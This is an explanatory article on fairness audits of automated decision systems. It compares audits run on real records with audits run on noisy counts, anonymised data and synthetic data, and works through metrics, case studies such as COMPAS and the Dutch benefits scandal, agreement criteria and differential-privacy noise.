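# Fairness audits on synthetic or anonymised data compared with audits on real data

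## What a fairness audit measures and what can replace the real records

A fairness audit tests whether an automated decision system treats groups of people differently. The system, called the audited model, may score loan applicants, rank job candidates or pick benefit claims for a fraud check. The auditor sorts the people the model has assessed by sex, race or another characteristic, called the protected attribute, and compares the results for each group. Companies audit their own systems, and regulators, journalists and academics audit them from outside. Some laws require audits. New York City, for example, has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

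A fairness audit uses simple arithmetic, but it needs records about individual people, including details that privacy law strictly protects. Auditors therefore often work instead from a table of counts, a less detailed copy of the records or records of invented people. Substitute data is any data used in place of the real records.

### The four metrics, from one small example

For example, a lender's model might approve or refuse loans for two groups of 100 applicants. Group A is the one the auditor worries about, and group B is the comparison. If the auditor also knows who would have repaid, they can compare the decisions with the true outcomes in a small table for each group, called a confusion matrix.

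| | A: approved | A: refused | B: approved | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 28 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| Would not repay | 3 | 57 | 10 | 40 |

The model approves 31 of the 100 people in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B. Among people who would repay, it approves 28 of 40 in A (a true-positive rate of 70%) and 40 of 50 in B (80%). Among people who would not, it approves 3 of 60 in A (a false-positive rate of 5%) and 10 of 50 in B (20%). Four disparity metrics can be calculated from these rates. In the formulas, Ŷ = 1 means the model approved the person and Y = 1 means the person would repay.

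| Metric | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap (SPD) | Pr(Ŷ=1 ∣ A) − Pr(Ŷ=1 ∣ B) | 0.31 − 0.50 = −0.19 |
| True-positive-rate gap | Pr(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, A) − Pr(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, B) | 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 |
| Average odds gap (AOD) | ½ (false-positive-rate gap + true-positive-rate gap) | ½ (−0.15 − 0.10) = −0.125 |
| Disparate impact ratio | Pr(Ŷ=1 ∣ A) ÷ Pr(Ŷ=1 ∣ B) | 0.31 ÷ 0.50 = 0.62 |

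At parity, the three gaps are zero and the ratio is one. This lender's ratio is below 0.8, a common warning line, so the lender has a problem.

The metrics measure different things. A model that made no mistakes would approve 40 people in group A and 50 in group B, which leaves a selection-rate gap of −0.10 and a true-positive-rate gap of zero. Whether the selection-rate gap is unfair depends on how far the auditor trusts the "true" outcomes. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a study of how poor data affects audits, uses the selection-rate gap for a model that predicts reoffending, because the outcome data come from re-arrests, which reflect the racial history of policing. The average odds gap can be zero even when a model's error rates differ between groups, because the two gaps it averages can cancel out. If the lending model had wrongly approved 30% of the non-repayers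 in group A, the false-positive-rate gap would be +0.10 and the true-positive-rate gap would still be −0.10, so the average would be zero.

Papers can also report the same gap with opposite signs, so the signs need checking before a comparison. AIF360, a widely used open-source library of fairness metrics, subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, as the table above does. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the other way round, so the lender's −0.19 would come out as +0.19. A "positive" decision can also be bad for the person it concerns, as in fraud detection, where it means an investigation.

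The abbreviation EOD is the most confusing, since it stands for two different metrics. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) uses it for equal opportunity difference, which is the true-positive-rate gap. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for an equalized odds measure, the larger of the true-positive-rate and false-positive-rate gaps. AIF360 contains both metrics under their full names. The equalized odds version also has no settled formula, because *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) takes the mean of the two absolute gaps. Arcolezi and colleagues write "Equalized Odds Difference" but give the formula for the true-positive-rate gap alone. For the lender above, an "EOD" could be 0.10, 0.15 or 0.125 in size, depending on the paper, so the only safe way to interpret it is to read the formula. "Disparate impact" needs the same check, because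 *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source library Fairlearn, lists it as an alternative name for demographic parity, the condition that the selection-rate gap is zero.

### What the auditor receives

Outside auditors rarely choose their data. Zaccour and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: counts only, person-level records with the model's decisions, and person-level records without those decisions.

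**Counts only.** The auditor gets only a confusion matrix for each group. They can calculate all four metrics, which need just eight numbers, but can't query the model, check the counts for errors, or split the groups further, for example by race and sex together.

Zaccour and colleagues use the Dutch childcare allowance case as their example. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a "risk classification model" with self-learning elements to pick out benefit claims that might be wrong or fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority suspended the benefits of parents whom the system selected and investigated them. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) later published an audit, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). The Institute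 compared people of foreign origin with people of Dutch origin, and its staff used the tax authority's laptops and software to analyse data on every recipient, 527,838 people for 2014 and 664,036 for 2018. Zaccour and colleagues describe the audit as a comparison of gender groups from confusion matrices alone, which the Institute's report does not support.

The records never left the authority's systems, though, and the published findings consist of aggregate figures. According to an English account on the site of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Institute made a two-by-two table for each process, showing foreign or Dutch origin against selected or not selected. In 2014 the risk model selected 2.69% of recipients of foreign origin and 0.33% of those of Dutch origin. The difference between these rates is only 2.4 percentage points, but their ratio is about eight. When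 few people are selected, a small difference can go with a large ratio, and the Institute reported odds ratios (8.39 for the risk model). It had no data on whose claims were wrong, so it could not calculate metrics that depend on true outcomes. The selection rates still gave it grounds to presume indirect discrimination, and the burden of proof in individual complaints moved to the tax authority.

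In another Dutch case, auditors used aggregate figures in place of the one column they lacked. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO, the agency that pays student grants, scored students for fraud risk by type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Holstege and colleagues had DUO's data on the students, but for the students' origin they had only aggregate statistics from the national statistics office. These were enough to show that the groups with high risk scores were also the groups with more students of non-European background.

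In an audit on **records with decisions**, the auditor has one row per person, with the protected attribute, the true outcome and either the model's output or a way to get it by running the model. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists obtained scores for 18,610 people through a public records request to a Florida sheriff's office. They matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. When they checked 400 matches, they found errors in 3.75% of them, so real records can contain errors too.

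The published tables cover 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. The tool rated 59% of the black defendants medium or high risk, against 35% of the white ones, a selection-rate gap of 0.24. It gave these ratings to 45% of black and 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend, and to 72% and 52% of those who did. The average odds gap is therefore about 0.21, and the rate was higher for black defendants in every comparison. Of the people rated medium or high risk, however, 63% of the black and 59% of the white defendants went on to reoffend, so the tool looks nearly even by that measure. Anyone can calculate these figures from the tables alone. ProPublica also had the records, so it could adjust for age, sex and prior offences, and it found that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

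Sometimes the auditor has records of people's groups and true outcomes, but neither the model's outputs nor any way to query it. An auditor who knows the model's type and settings can train a copy on part of the records and audit the copy on the rest. Zaccour and colleagues simulate this with 70% of the audit data for training and 30% for measurement. The copy may behave differently from the original model, and training it leaves less data for the audit's measurements.

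One real example is the audit of the French family allowance fund, the CNAF, whose algorithm scores benefit recipients to detect overpayments and errors. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* describes how the French digital rights group fought for many months to get the source code. The group had the model's formula but no records with known outcomes, so in 2023 it rebuilt the score and ran invented typical claimants through it. This method can show that a score rises when a claimant has a certain trait, but it cannot give the selection rate among real people with that trait, because it uses no data about them. The audit still had consequences. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) reports that in October 2024 a coalition led by La Quadrature du Net asked France's highest administrative court to stop the system. By January 2026 ten more organisations had joined the case and the fund had released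 the code of its current algorithm. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) adds that the coalition had also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that acknowledged discriminatory effects.

### Three kinds of substitute

At any of these levels, the data holder can alter what it hands over.

**Noisy counts** are true counts plus a random amount. The usual method follows differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's record can change what the data holder releases. If two datasets differ in a single person's record, the probability of any given output from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by about 10%, so an observer learns almost nothing from the output about whether that person was in the data. At ε = 10 they can differ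 by a factor of about 22,000, which is a weak guarantee. A smaller ε needs more noise. For a simple count, a standard method adds noise whose average size is 1/ε, so about 1 person at ε = 1 and about 10 at ε = 0.1. In the lender's table, noise of 10 would hide the 3 wrongly approved people in group A, but it would make little difference in a table with thousands in each cell.

**Anonymised records** still describe real people, but in less detail. Deleting names and identity numbers is not enough, since a postcode, a birth date and a sex together often identify somebody. The common remedy is k-anonymity. The data holder picks the traits that could identify a person in combination, then coarsens values (an age of 34 becomes "30 to 39") or deletes records until everyone left shares their combination of values with at least k − 1 others. This can still reveal a sensitive trait, such as a diagnosis,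 if everyone in a group with the same combination shares it. Arcolezi and colleagues also study two stricter rules that address this problem. Under ℓ-diversity, each group must contain at least ℓ different values of the sensitive trait. Under t-closeness, the distribution of those values in each group must stay within a distance t of the distribution in the whole dataset. Data holders often also drop columns or send only a sample.

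**Synthetic records** describe invented people. The data holder fits a statistical or machine-learning model, called a generator, to the real records and draws new rows from it. The new file should resemble the real one overall, and one way to check this is to compare their marginals, which are tables of counts for one or more attributes. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, give a toy example in which the real file holds 24 white men, 33 white women, 13 black men and 47 black women, and the synthetic version holds 22, 35, 10 and 46. Synthetic data can still expose private information, because a generator can reproduce details of the real records. A data holder who wants a formal privacy guarantee adds differentially private noise while fitting the generator, as Yuan and Wang do.

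Data holders have several reasons to offer substitutes for real records. European data protection law restricts the handling of data on ethnicity, health or religion and requires organisations to share no more than a task needs. Yuan and Wang point out that an auditor who stores real records becomes a target for thieves, and that published results can reveal facts about individuals even if nobody steals the records. They propose that auditors make a synthetic copy as soon as the real data arrives, keep the copy and discard the original. Sharing less also protects trade secrets. Zaccour and colleagues raise the possibility that an organisation could hand over poor data, take credit for openness and keep the disparities in its model hidden.

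The main question for an auditor using a substitute is whether the real records would have led to the same conclusion. Answering it requires a baseline audit, which is the same audit run on the real records, with a confidence interval. Auditors in the field usually cannot run one, because they use a substitute when they cannot get the real records. Researchers can, because they start from public datasets and make the substitute themselves. They often use the same few datasets, including the COMPAS records and Adult, a US census extract that models use to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. The answer also affects access to real data in the EU. The AI Act lets organisations process sensitive personal data to detect bias only where that is strictly necessary, which is harder to argue if a substitute would give the same conclusion.

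## Deciding whether two audits reached the same conclusion

Suppose the lender from the earlier example gives the auditor synthetic records instead of its 200 real ones, and the auditor finds a selection-rate gap of −0.07. The baseline audit on the real records found a gap of −0.19. Both audits find that the model approves fewer people in group A, but the gap in the real records is nearly three times as large. Whether the audits agree depends on the criterion, and researchers have used at least five. The lender's two results meet two of these criteria and fail three.

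| Criterion | The lender's results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference between metric values (here, at most 0.1) | The difference is 0.12 | Disagree |
| Value inside the baseline's 95% confidence interval | The interval runs from −0.32 to −0.06 | Agree |
| Same side of a threshold (here, a gap of 0.1) | 0.19 is above it, 0.07 is below | Disagree |
| Same disadvantaged group | Group A both times | Agree |
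| Same ranking of models | A rival model has a gap of −0.10 on the real records and −0.09 on the substitute, so it looks fairer on one and less fair on the other | Disagree |

With a threshold of 0.05, the audits would agree on that criterion too.

### The five criteria

The simplest approach is to compare the numbers directly. Yuan and Wang average the differences over six metrics and treat an average below 0.1 as a good match. *Beyond Internal Data* uses the bootstrap, recalculating each metric on many random samples drawn with replacement from the records, and then takes the difference between the real-data and synthetic-data averages. A difference of 0.05 between the audits matters much more when the real gap between groups is 0.06 than when it is 0.40. When the real gaps are small, almost any substitute dataset passes, including one with no difference between groups.

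The confidence interval takes chance into account. With only 200 applicants, the lender's real gap could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.32 to −0.06, so the substitute's gap of −0.07 falls just inside the interval. With 20,000 applicants and the same approval rates, the interval would run from about −0.20 to −0.18, and the same substitute would fail. The test is therefore easier to pass when the real sample is small. Health researchers call this test "estimate agreement", and *Should we synthesize more than we need* reports it alongside the proportion by which the real and synthetic intervals overlap. A substitute should not be expected to pass every time, because even a second real sample of the same size would give an estimate outside the first sample's 95% interval about one time in six, as both samples vary. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that bootstrap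 intervals are unreliable for very small groups, so the interval itself may be wrong for them.

Audits often end in a pass or a fail, and a tiny change can move a result across the threshold. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the trained model, records and decision rule the same and changed only how the computer ran the model. In one test, a language model with 24 billion parameters predicted from census records whether people had a job, and the largest selection-rate gap allowed between the sexes was 0.05. The model failed with 32-bit arithmetic, where the gap was 0.0567, and passed with a common low-precision setup, where it was 0.0417. Across their smaller models, low-precision setups changed 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the threshold and none of the other 43. A changed verdict is therefore weak evidence against a substitute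 dataset if the baseline audit's confidence interval contains the threshold, and much stronger evidence if it does not.

Some researchers check only whether both audits find the same group disadvantaged. *Epistemic Parity* (Rosenblatt, Herman and colleagues, 2022) tried to reproduce findings from eight published social science papers, many of them comparisons between two groups, on differentially private synthetic data. It counted a finding as preserved if the two numbers being compared stayed in the same order. Rosenblatt and colleagues made many synthetic datasets for each paper and reported the share in which the finding held. The best generators did well on five of the eight papers. The test deliberately ignores changes in the size of a difference, so it treats gaps of −0.19 and −0.001 as agreeing. If two groups are truly equal, their order is random and the test is uninformative.

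"Decision agreement", a stricter version from health research, requires both results to have the same direction and the same statistical significance. Even the expected rate of agreement has a natural limit below 100%. *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* gives an expected rate of about 80% in its simulations, because its analyses have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

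A regulator deciding which of several lenders to investigate first may only need to know which model has the largest gap. *Synthetic Data* (2022) separates the ranking of models from their scores, because an analyst can choose a model using synthetic data and then retrain it on the real data. *Reimagining Synthetic Tabular Data Generation through Data-Centric AI* (2023) measures how closely two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Both papers rank models by how well they predict, but an auditor can rank them by their gaps instead. Substitute data that halved every gap would hide several disparities and still rank the models correctly.

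### Three errors

When two audits differ on whether there is a disparity, or on which group it affects, the substitute has caused one of three errors. A missed disparity is a gap that appears in the real records but not in the substitute. A false alarm is a gap that appears only in the substitute. In a reversed finding, both show a gap, but the substitute shows the wrong group as disadvantaged. Zaccour and colleagues call these Type 2, Type 1 and "reverse" errors. They count the audits as agreeing if their 95% intervals both include zero or both lie on the same side of it.

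If an audit misses a disparity, a harmful model stays in use. If it reports a disparity that does not exist, a company may retrain the model under unnecessary fairness constraints, which will probably make it worse for every group (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022, *De-biasing "bias" measurement*). If it reports a disparity in the wrong direction, the resulting correction could widen the real gap.

The number of errors depends on how the auditor defines a disparity. If a disparity is a gap whose interval excludes zero, the lender's substitute misses one, because a gap of −0.07 in 200 records has an interval from about −0.20 to 0.07. If a disparity is a gap larger than 0.05 in either direction, the substitute makes no error.

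### How the criterion changes Yuan and Wang's result

Yuan and Wang propose that auditors keep a synthetic copy of the data and discard the real records. They tested this on three public datasets: Adult (about 30,000 people), COMPAS (about 7,000) and Diabetes, a hospital dataset (about 100,000). In each they compared women with everyone else. They generated the synthetic data with the method that won a 2018 competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. The method measures how closely each pair of attributes is related and picks strongly related pairs that link all the attributes in a tree. It then counts the values of each attribute and the combinations of values in each chosen pair, adds noise to the counts, fits a model to them and draws synthetic people from that model. The privacy budget was ε = 1, half for the single attributes and half for the pairs.

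Yuan and Wang made 100 synthetic versions of each dataset. They then ran five models, which users of the data science site Kaggle had tuned to do well on the original data, on the real records and on all 100 synthetic versions. The six metrics are the gaps in selection rate, true-positive rate, false-positive rate, overall accuracy, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and the share of negative predictions that are correct. All six are unsigned, and the synthetic scores are averages over the 100 versions.

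They found that the average difference between real and synthetic scores was below 0.1 for every model, and concluded that synthetic data is a good approximation for fairness auditing. Their tables also allow a stricter test. The table below adds the average difference an auditor would get by ignoring the data and writing zero for every metric. It also shows how many of the six verdicts per model change between the real and synthetic records if an auditor treats any gap above 0.05, or above 0.1, as a disparity.

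| Audit | Selection-rate gap, real | Selection-rate gap, synthetic | Average difference, six metrics | Average difference if every score were zero | Changed verdicts at 0.05 | Changed verdicts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.1933 | 0.0114 | 0.0775 | 0.0919 | 3 | 3 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.0139 | 0.0047 | 0.0829 | 0.0968 | 3 | 2 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.1721 | 0.0046 | 0.0945 | 0.1106 | 5 | 4 |
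| COMPAS, random forest | 0.1310 | 0.0809 | 0.0727 | 0.0870 | 3 | 3 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.0135 | 0.0015 | 0.0078 | 0.0108 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who reported zero for every disparity would pass the test of an average difference below 0.1 in four of the five audits and narrowly fail it in the other. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that the synthetic data kept the disparities.

At a threshold of 0.05, 14 of the 30 verdicts change when the audit uses synthetic records instead of real ones. Two of the changes are false alarms and 12 are missed disparities. The real records show 14 disparities, and the synthetic records show only two of them, both on COMPAS. At a threshold of 0.1, the real records show 12 disparities and the synthetic records miss all of them, with no false alarms. Few of the changed verdicts are borderline. For example, the random forest on Adult has a selection-rate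 gap of 0.1933 on the real records, with a sampling error of about one percentage point for 30,000 people, but a gap of only 0.0114 on the synthetic records. No verdicts change on Diabetes because it has no real gap above 0.03.

Both false alarms are on COMPAS. The false-positive-rate gap rises from 0.0249 on real data to 0.0802 on synthetic data, and the true-positive-rate gap rises from 0.0177 to 0.0825. Both synthetic gaps are close to the synthetic selection-rate gap of 0.0809, probably because the outcome column in the synthetic data had lost most of its connection to the traits the model uses. The people marked as reoffenders and the people not marked would then each be close to a random sample, so the selection-rate gap within each set would be about the same as the gap overall.

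The ranking criterion gives a mixed result. On the real Adult records, nearest neighbours has by far the largest true-positive-rate gap, 0.1667, against 0.0114 for the random forest. On the synthetic records, the random forest has the larger gap of the two, 0.0303 against 0.0110. Logistic regression has the smallest gap on both sets of records.

The scores in these tables have no sign, so readers can't use them to count reversed findings. If half of the synthetic versions put women 8 points ahead and half put them 8 points behind, the average would still be 0.08. Unsigned measures also tend to come out too high, because noise in either direction adds to the score. Lum and colleagues show this for several common ways of summarising differences between groups. Some of the small synthetic gaps in the table may therefore be noise around zero.

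Yuan and Wang attribute the errors to the generator's training data, which includes the protected attribute and the true outcome but not the model's decisions, because those don't exist until the model runs on the synthetic records. They argue that this most affects the metrics for how often predictions are right, because those use the model's decisions twice, once to choose the people to look at and once to count them. Those metrics do have large errors in several of the audits. But the explanation does not fit nearest neighbours on Adult, where the errors on these two metrics are 0.0720 and 0.0874, smaller than the errors of 0.1675 on the selection-rate gap and 0.1557 on the true-positive-rate gap.

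Another possible cause is that the generator never counted the pair of protected attribute and outcome. Yuan and Wang report, without giving figures, that the synthetic data became more accurate when they forced the generator to count this pair. A tree that links Adult's 14 attributes contains only 13 of the 91 possible pairs, so the generator never counts most relationships directly and may leave out the one an auditor needs. Forcing that pair in is easy, since an auditor nearly always knows in advance which attribute and outcome matter. Doing so would preserve the real difference in outcomes between women and men, but it would not guarantee that the selection-rate gap is preserved, because that gap depends on how sex relates to all the traits the model uses.

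### Which model the audit tests

Yuan and Wang ran existing models on synthetic records. Many papers on synthetic data and fairness instead train new models on the synthetic records, so their results bear on a different question. The difference is easiest to see in a formula. Let f be the audited model, trained on real records, and let g be a model trained on the substitute data. Each gives 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one. Let p(x∣A) be the share of group A with traits x in the real records, and q(x∣A) the same share in the substitute data. The last column of the table gives results for COMPAS from *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023), which compared racial groups and used MST, the same generator that Yuan and Wang use.

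| Model trained on | Model tested on | Selection-rate gap | COMPAS, with MST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | Real records (baseline audit) | Σ f(x) [p(x∣A) − p(x∣B)] | −0.205 |
| Real records | Substitute | Σ f(x) [q(x∣A) − q(x∣B)] | not measured |
| Substitute | Real records | Σ g(x) [p(x∣A) − p(x∣B)] | −0.182 |
| Substitute | Substitute | Σ g(x) [q(x∣A) − q(x∣B)] | −0.101 |

An audit measures how an existing model treats people. Testing that fixed model on the substitute measures this directly, because the only change from the baseline is that q replaces p. The formula also shows that if the substitute changes the share of people with certain traits by the same amount in both groups, the change cancels out. An error appears only when the substitute distorts the groups differently, and only among people the model marks positive.

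Training on the substitute and testing on real records shows whether the substitute is useful for building models. *FairGAN* (2018), a method for generating data from which to train fairer classifiers, therefore calls this the only meaningful setting for its purpose. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses it to measure how much accuracy a model loses, overall and by group, when it learns from synthetic instead of real US census survey data. Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, trained models on synthetic student records and found that methods for removing bias improved fairness more on synthetic data than on real data. Developers can use that finding, but a university can't use it to judge whether the model already scoring its students is fair, because the model tested is not the one in use.

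When an audit uses substitute data for both training and testing, the model and the test records both differ from the real ones, and the resulting errors can add up or hide each other. Pereira and colleagues trained logistic regression models on data from seven differentially private generators, with ε = 5, and tested each model on real and synthetic records. With MST on COMPAS, the model trained on synthetic data had nearly the same gap on real people as the model trained on real data, but the synthetic test showed only about half of that gap. With DP-GAN, the gap changed direction, from 0.072 on real records to −0.089 on synthetic ones. With PATE-GAN on Adult, both tests gave a gap of 0.000, but they matched because the model gave almost nobody a positive prediction. A model trained on the real Adult records had a gap of 0.189.

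The best generator in Pereira and colleagues' study, MWEM PGM, gave −0.218 on real COMPAS records and −0.190 on synthetic ones, close to the baseline of −0.205. But they did not test the model trained on real data on synthetic records, which is the test an auditor needs.

Auditors who have to train a copy of the audited model and have only synthetic data must both train and test on that data.

### How often real samples mislead

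Zaccour and colleagues designed their simulation around the auditor's question, starting with two real datasets. The recidivism dataset covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The health insurance dataset covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. Both audits compare Black and white people, but the New York data includes Native Americans in the Black group.

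The simulated organisation trains its model on 70% of the records, and the other 30% become the audit set, about 7,750 people for recidivism and 66,500 for health insurance. For the baseline audit, Zaccour and colleagues calculate the metrics on the complete audit set, with 500 bootstrap samples to get a 95% interval. They then damage the audit set in one of five ways: removing records, removing columns, removing some of one group's values, adding noise to the counts, or replacing the records with synthetic ones. They repeat the audit and check how many of the new values fall inside the baseline interval. They do this for 100 random splits of the data, so the results do not depend on a single split. They tried four types of model, found that the type made no difference, and report mainly on gradient-boosted trees.

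They use the same data to simulate all three levels of access: counts only, records with the model's decisions, and records without them. At the first two levels, the auditor measures the same original model. At the third, the auditor has to train a copy on part of the audit set and test it on the rest.

Both original models have fairly small racial gaps, so testing them alone could not show how well a damaged dataset preserves a large one. Zaccour and colleagues therefore created an artificial version of each case with a very large gap, by assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other group. In real data, groups have different selection rates because their members differ in income, age, past arrests and so on, whereas here the group label depends on the model's prediction. The high-disparity results are best read as a stress test,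 and they may not show how well a substitute would preserve a large gap that arose naturally.

The sample-size experiment uses only real records, so it shows how much audits vary even with perfect data. When Zaccour and colleagues kept 30% of the audit set, on average only 68% of the values fell inside the baseline interval. The typical estimate stayed correct as samples shrank, but the spread grew quickly below 1,000 people. In the recidivism case, the true selection-rate gap was −0.07, a disadvantage for Black people. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, would have led an auditor to report a slight disadvantage for white people instead. The sign almost never reversed with the very large artificial gaps, though estimates from small samples still got their size wrong.

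These error rates are higher than sampling theory would predict. The model marks roughly 70% of people as likely to reoffend, and at that rate the standard error of the gap in a sample of 1,000 is about 0.03. A true gap of −0.07 should then change sign in about 1% of samples of 1,000 and about 5% of samples of 500. The simulation also trains a new model for every split and resamples each small sample with the bootstrap, and this added variation probably explains part of the difference. The reported figures are therefore suited to comparisons with the study's own results on damaged data, but an auditor with a single fixed model should calculate the error rate for their own sample.

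A substitute dataset should be judged against a real sample of the same size. A synthetic file of 500 people that gives the wrong sign a quarter of the time in this simulation does no worse than 500 real records would, but the same error rate in a synthetic file of 7,500 people would be due to the generator.

Auditors who must train a copy of the model need more data for the same precision. Zaccour and colleagues found the copy as reliable as the original when both were tested on the same number of people, but training the copy uses up 70% of the records. For recidivism, they estimate that an auditor would need about 160% more records than the baseline audit to get 90% of values inside its interval.

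## Auditing from counts with noise added

Exact counts can reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a lender publishes its running total of women refused in May and again in June, and only one woman applied in between. Anyone who knows she applied can subtract the first total from the second and learn whether she was refused. Adding noise to the counts prevents this but makes them less precise. An auditor who knows the privacy budget and the group sizes can calculate how much precision is lost before seeing any data.

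### The Laplace mechanism on one group

The standard method is the Laplace mechanism. Take a group of 200 applicants, of whom the model selected 40.

1. The data holder works out how far one person can move the published number. Adding or removing one applicant changes the count of selected people by at most 1. This maximum is called the sensitivity.
2. The data holder draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero that falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε.
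3. The data holder adds the random number to the count and publishes the sum, so 40 might come out as 42.7 or 38.1.

If the true count is c, the probability density of publishing y is (ε/2)·exp(−ε|y − c|). When one person leaves the data, c changes by at most 1, so the density of any published value changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. For a group of 200 applicants with 40 selected, ε = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 people, or 1.4 percentage points of the selection rate. The rate already has a sampling error of about 2.8 points, because the number selected would vary between groups of 200 similar applicants. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total error rises only from 2.8 to 3.2 points. At ε = 0.05 the standard deviation of the noise is about 28 people,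 or 14 points, and about 7% of releases would give a count below zero.

| Group size (20% selected) | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 0.5 | Noise at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points | 14 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 0.14 points | 1.4 points |
| 20,000 | 0.3 points | 0.014 points | 0.14 points |

The error that the added noise causes in the rate is inversely proportional to the size of the group, while sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of that size. At this selection rate, the two errors are equal in a group of 50 people at ε = 0.5 and in a group of 5,000 at ε = 0.05.

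If a second group of 200 has 60 people selected, the gap is −10 points. Noise alone would reverse the sign of this gap in about 1 in 7,000 releases at ε = 0.5 and in 28% of releases at ε = 0.05.

Noise can also cause false alarms if the auditor leaves it out of the confidence interval. Suppose the true selection rate is 20% in both groups. At ε = 0.05, an ordinary 95% interval would exclude a difference of zero in more than half of all audits, instead of the intended 5%. Adding the variance of the noise to the sampling variance brings the rate back to about 5%. The auditor needs to know ε for this, so the data holder has to disclose it.

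### Noisy denominators and shared budgets

So far the auditor has known that the group has exactly 200 members. With a noisy confusion matrix, the auditor must also add up noisy cells to get the denominator. If the data holder adds noise to the 40 selected and the 160 refused, the error in the rate is roughly (0.8 × the noise in the first cell − 0.2 × the noise in the second) ÷ 200. At ε = 0.5 this has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, slightly smaller than with an exact denominator, because noise that raises the selected count also raises the total.

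*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) derives an error bound for several organisations that train a model together without pooling their records. The bound treats the denominator as exact, a cautious simplification when groups are large. Each organisation adds its own noise, so ten organisations together produce about three times as much as one.

The approximation breaks down when the noise is close to the size of the group. In a group of 30 at ε = 0.1, the noisy total would be zero or less in about 6% of releases, and a total just above zero can give a selection rate of several hundred percent. The approximation breaks down sooner for metrics that depend on true outcomes, because their denominators are smaller. In the lender's table, only 40 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay. At ε = 0.5, the noise in the true-positive-rate gap has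 a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the gap is 10 points.

The budget also has to cover every table the data holder releases. Groups that do not overlap can each use the full ε, since each person affects only one of them. But if the auditor wants separate tables for attributes such as sex, age band and origin, each applicant appears in all of them, so the budget is split between the tables. Ten tables under a total budget of 0.5 get 0.05 each, which puts the noise for a group of 200 back at 14 points. One large cross-table of all the attributes is sometimes better. With five yes/no attributes it has 32 cells, and the total for one sex is the sum of 16 of them, with noise of about 11 people, compared with about 14 from five separate tables. With ten attributes, the noise is about 64 people from the cross-table and 28 from separate tables.

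The amount of noise depends on which definition of differential privacy the data holder chooses. Some definitions protect against one person's record being replaced, as well as added or removed. A replacement can change two cells at once, so the noise has to double.

The other choice is whether to add noise to the counts or to the finished gap. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (2022) considers a compliance team that answers questions about the gaps of a company's models. The simplest way to protect a gap is to set the noise for the worst possible dataset, in which a group might have only one or two members. For the absolute selection-rate gap of one model, the sensitivity is then ½ regardless of the number of records, and it grows in proportion to the number of models. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 141 percentage points, although the gap itself cannot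 exceed 100. Adding noise to the counts instead, for two groups of 200 at the same ε, gives noise in the gap with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

### An audit simulation with noisy counts

In their simulated audits of the recidivism and health insurance models, Zaccour and colleagues added Laplace noise with a sensitivity of 1 to the confusion matrices. They varied ε from 0.01 to 10 and checked how often the resulting metrics fell inside the 95% interval of the baseline audit. The table shows how often this happened for the selection-rate gap in the recidivism case and the average odds gap in the health insurance case. "Small" is the model's real racial gap and "large" is the artificial one.

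| Case and number of records | Gap | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism, 7,750 | Small | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| Recidivism, 7,750 | Large | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| Recidivism, 5,000 | Large | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Recidivism, 1,000 | Small | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Recidivism, 1,000 | Large | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Insurance, 66,525 | Small | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Insurance, 66,525 | Large | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
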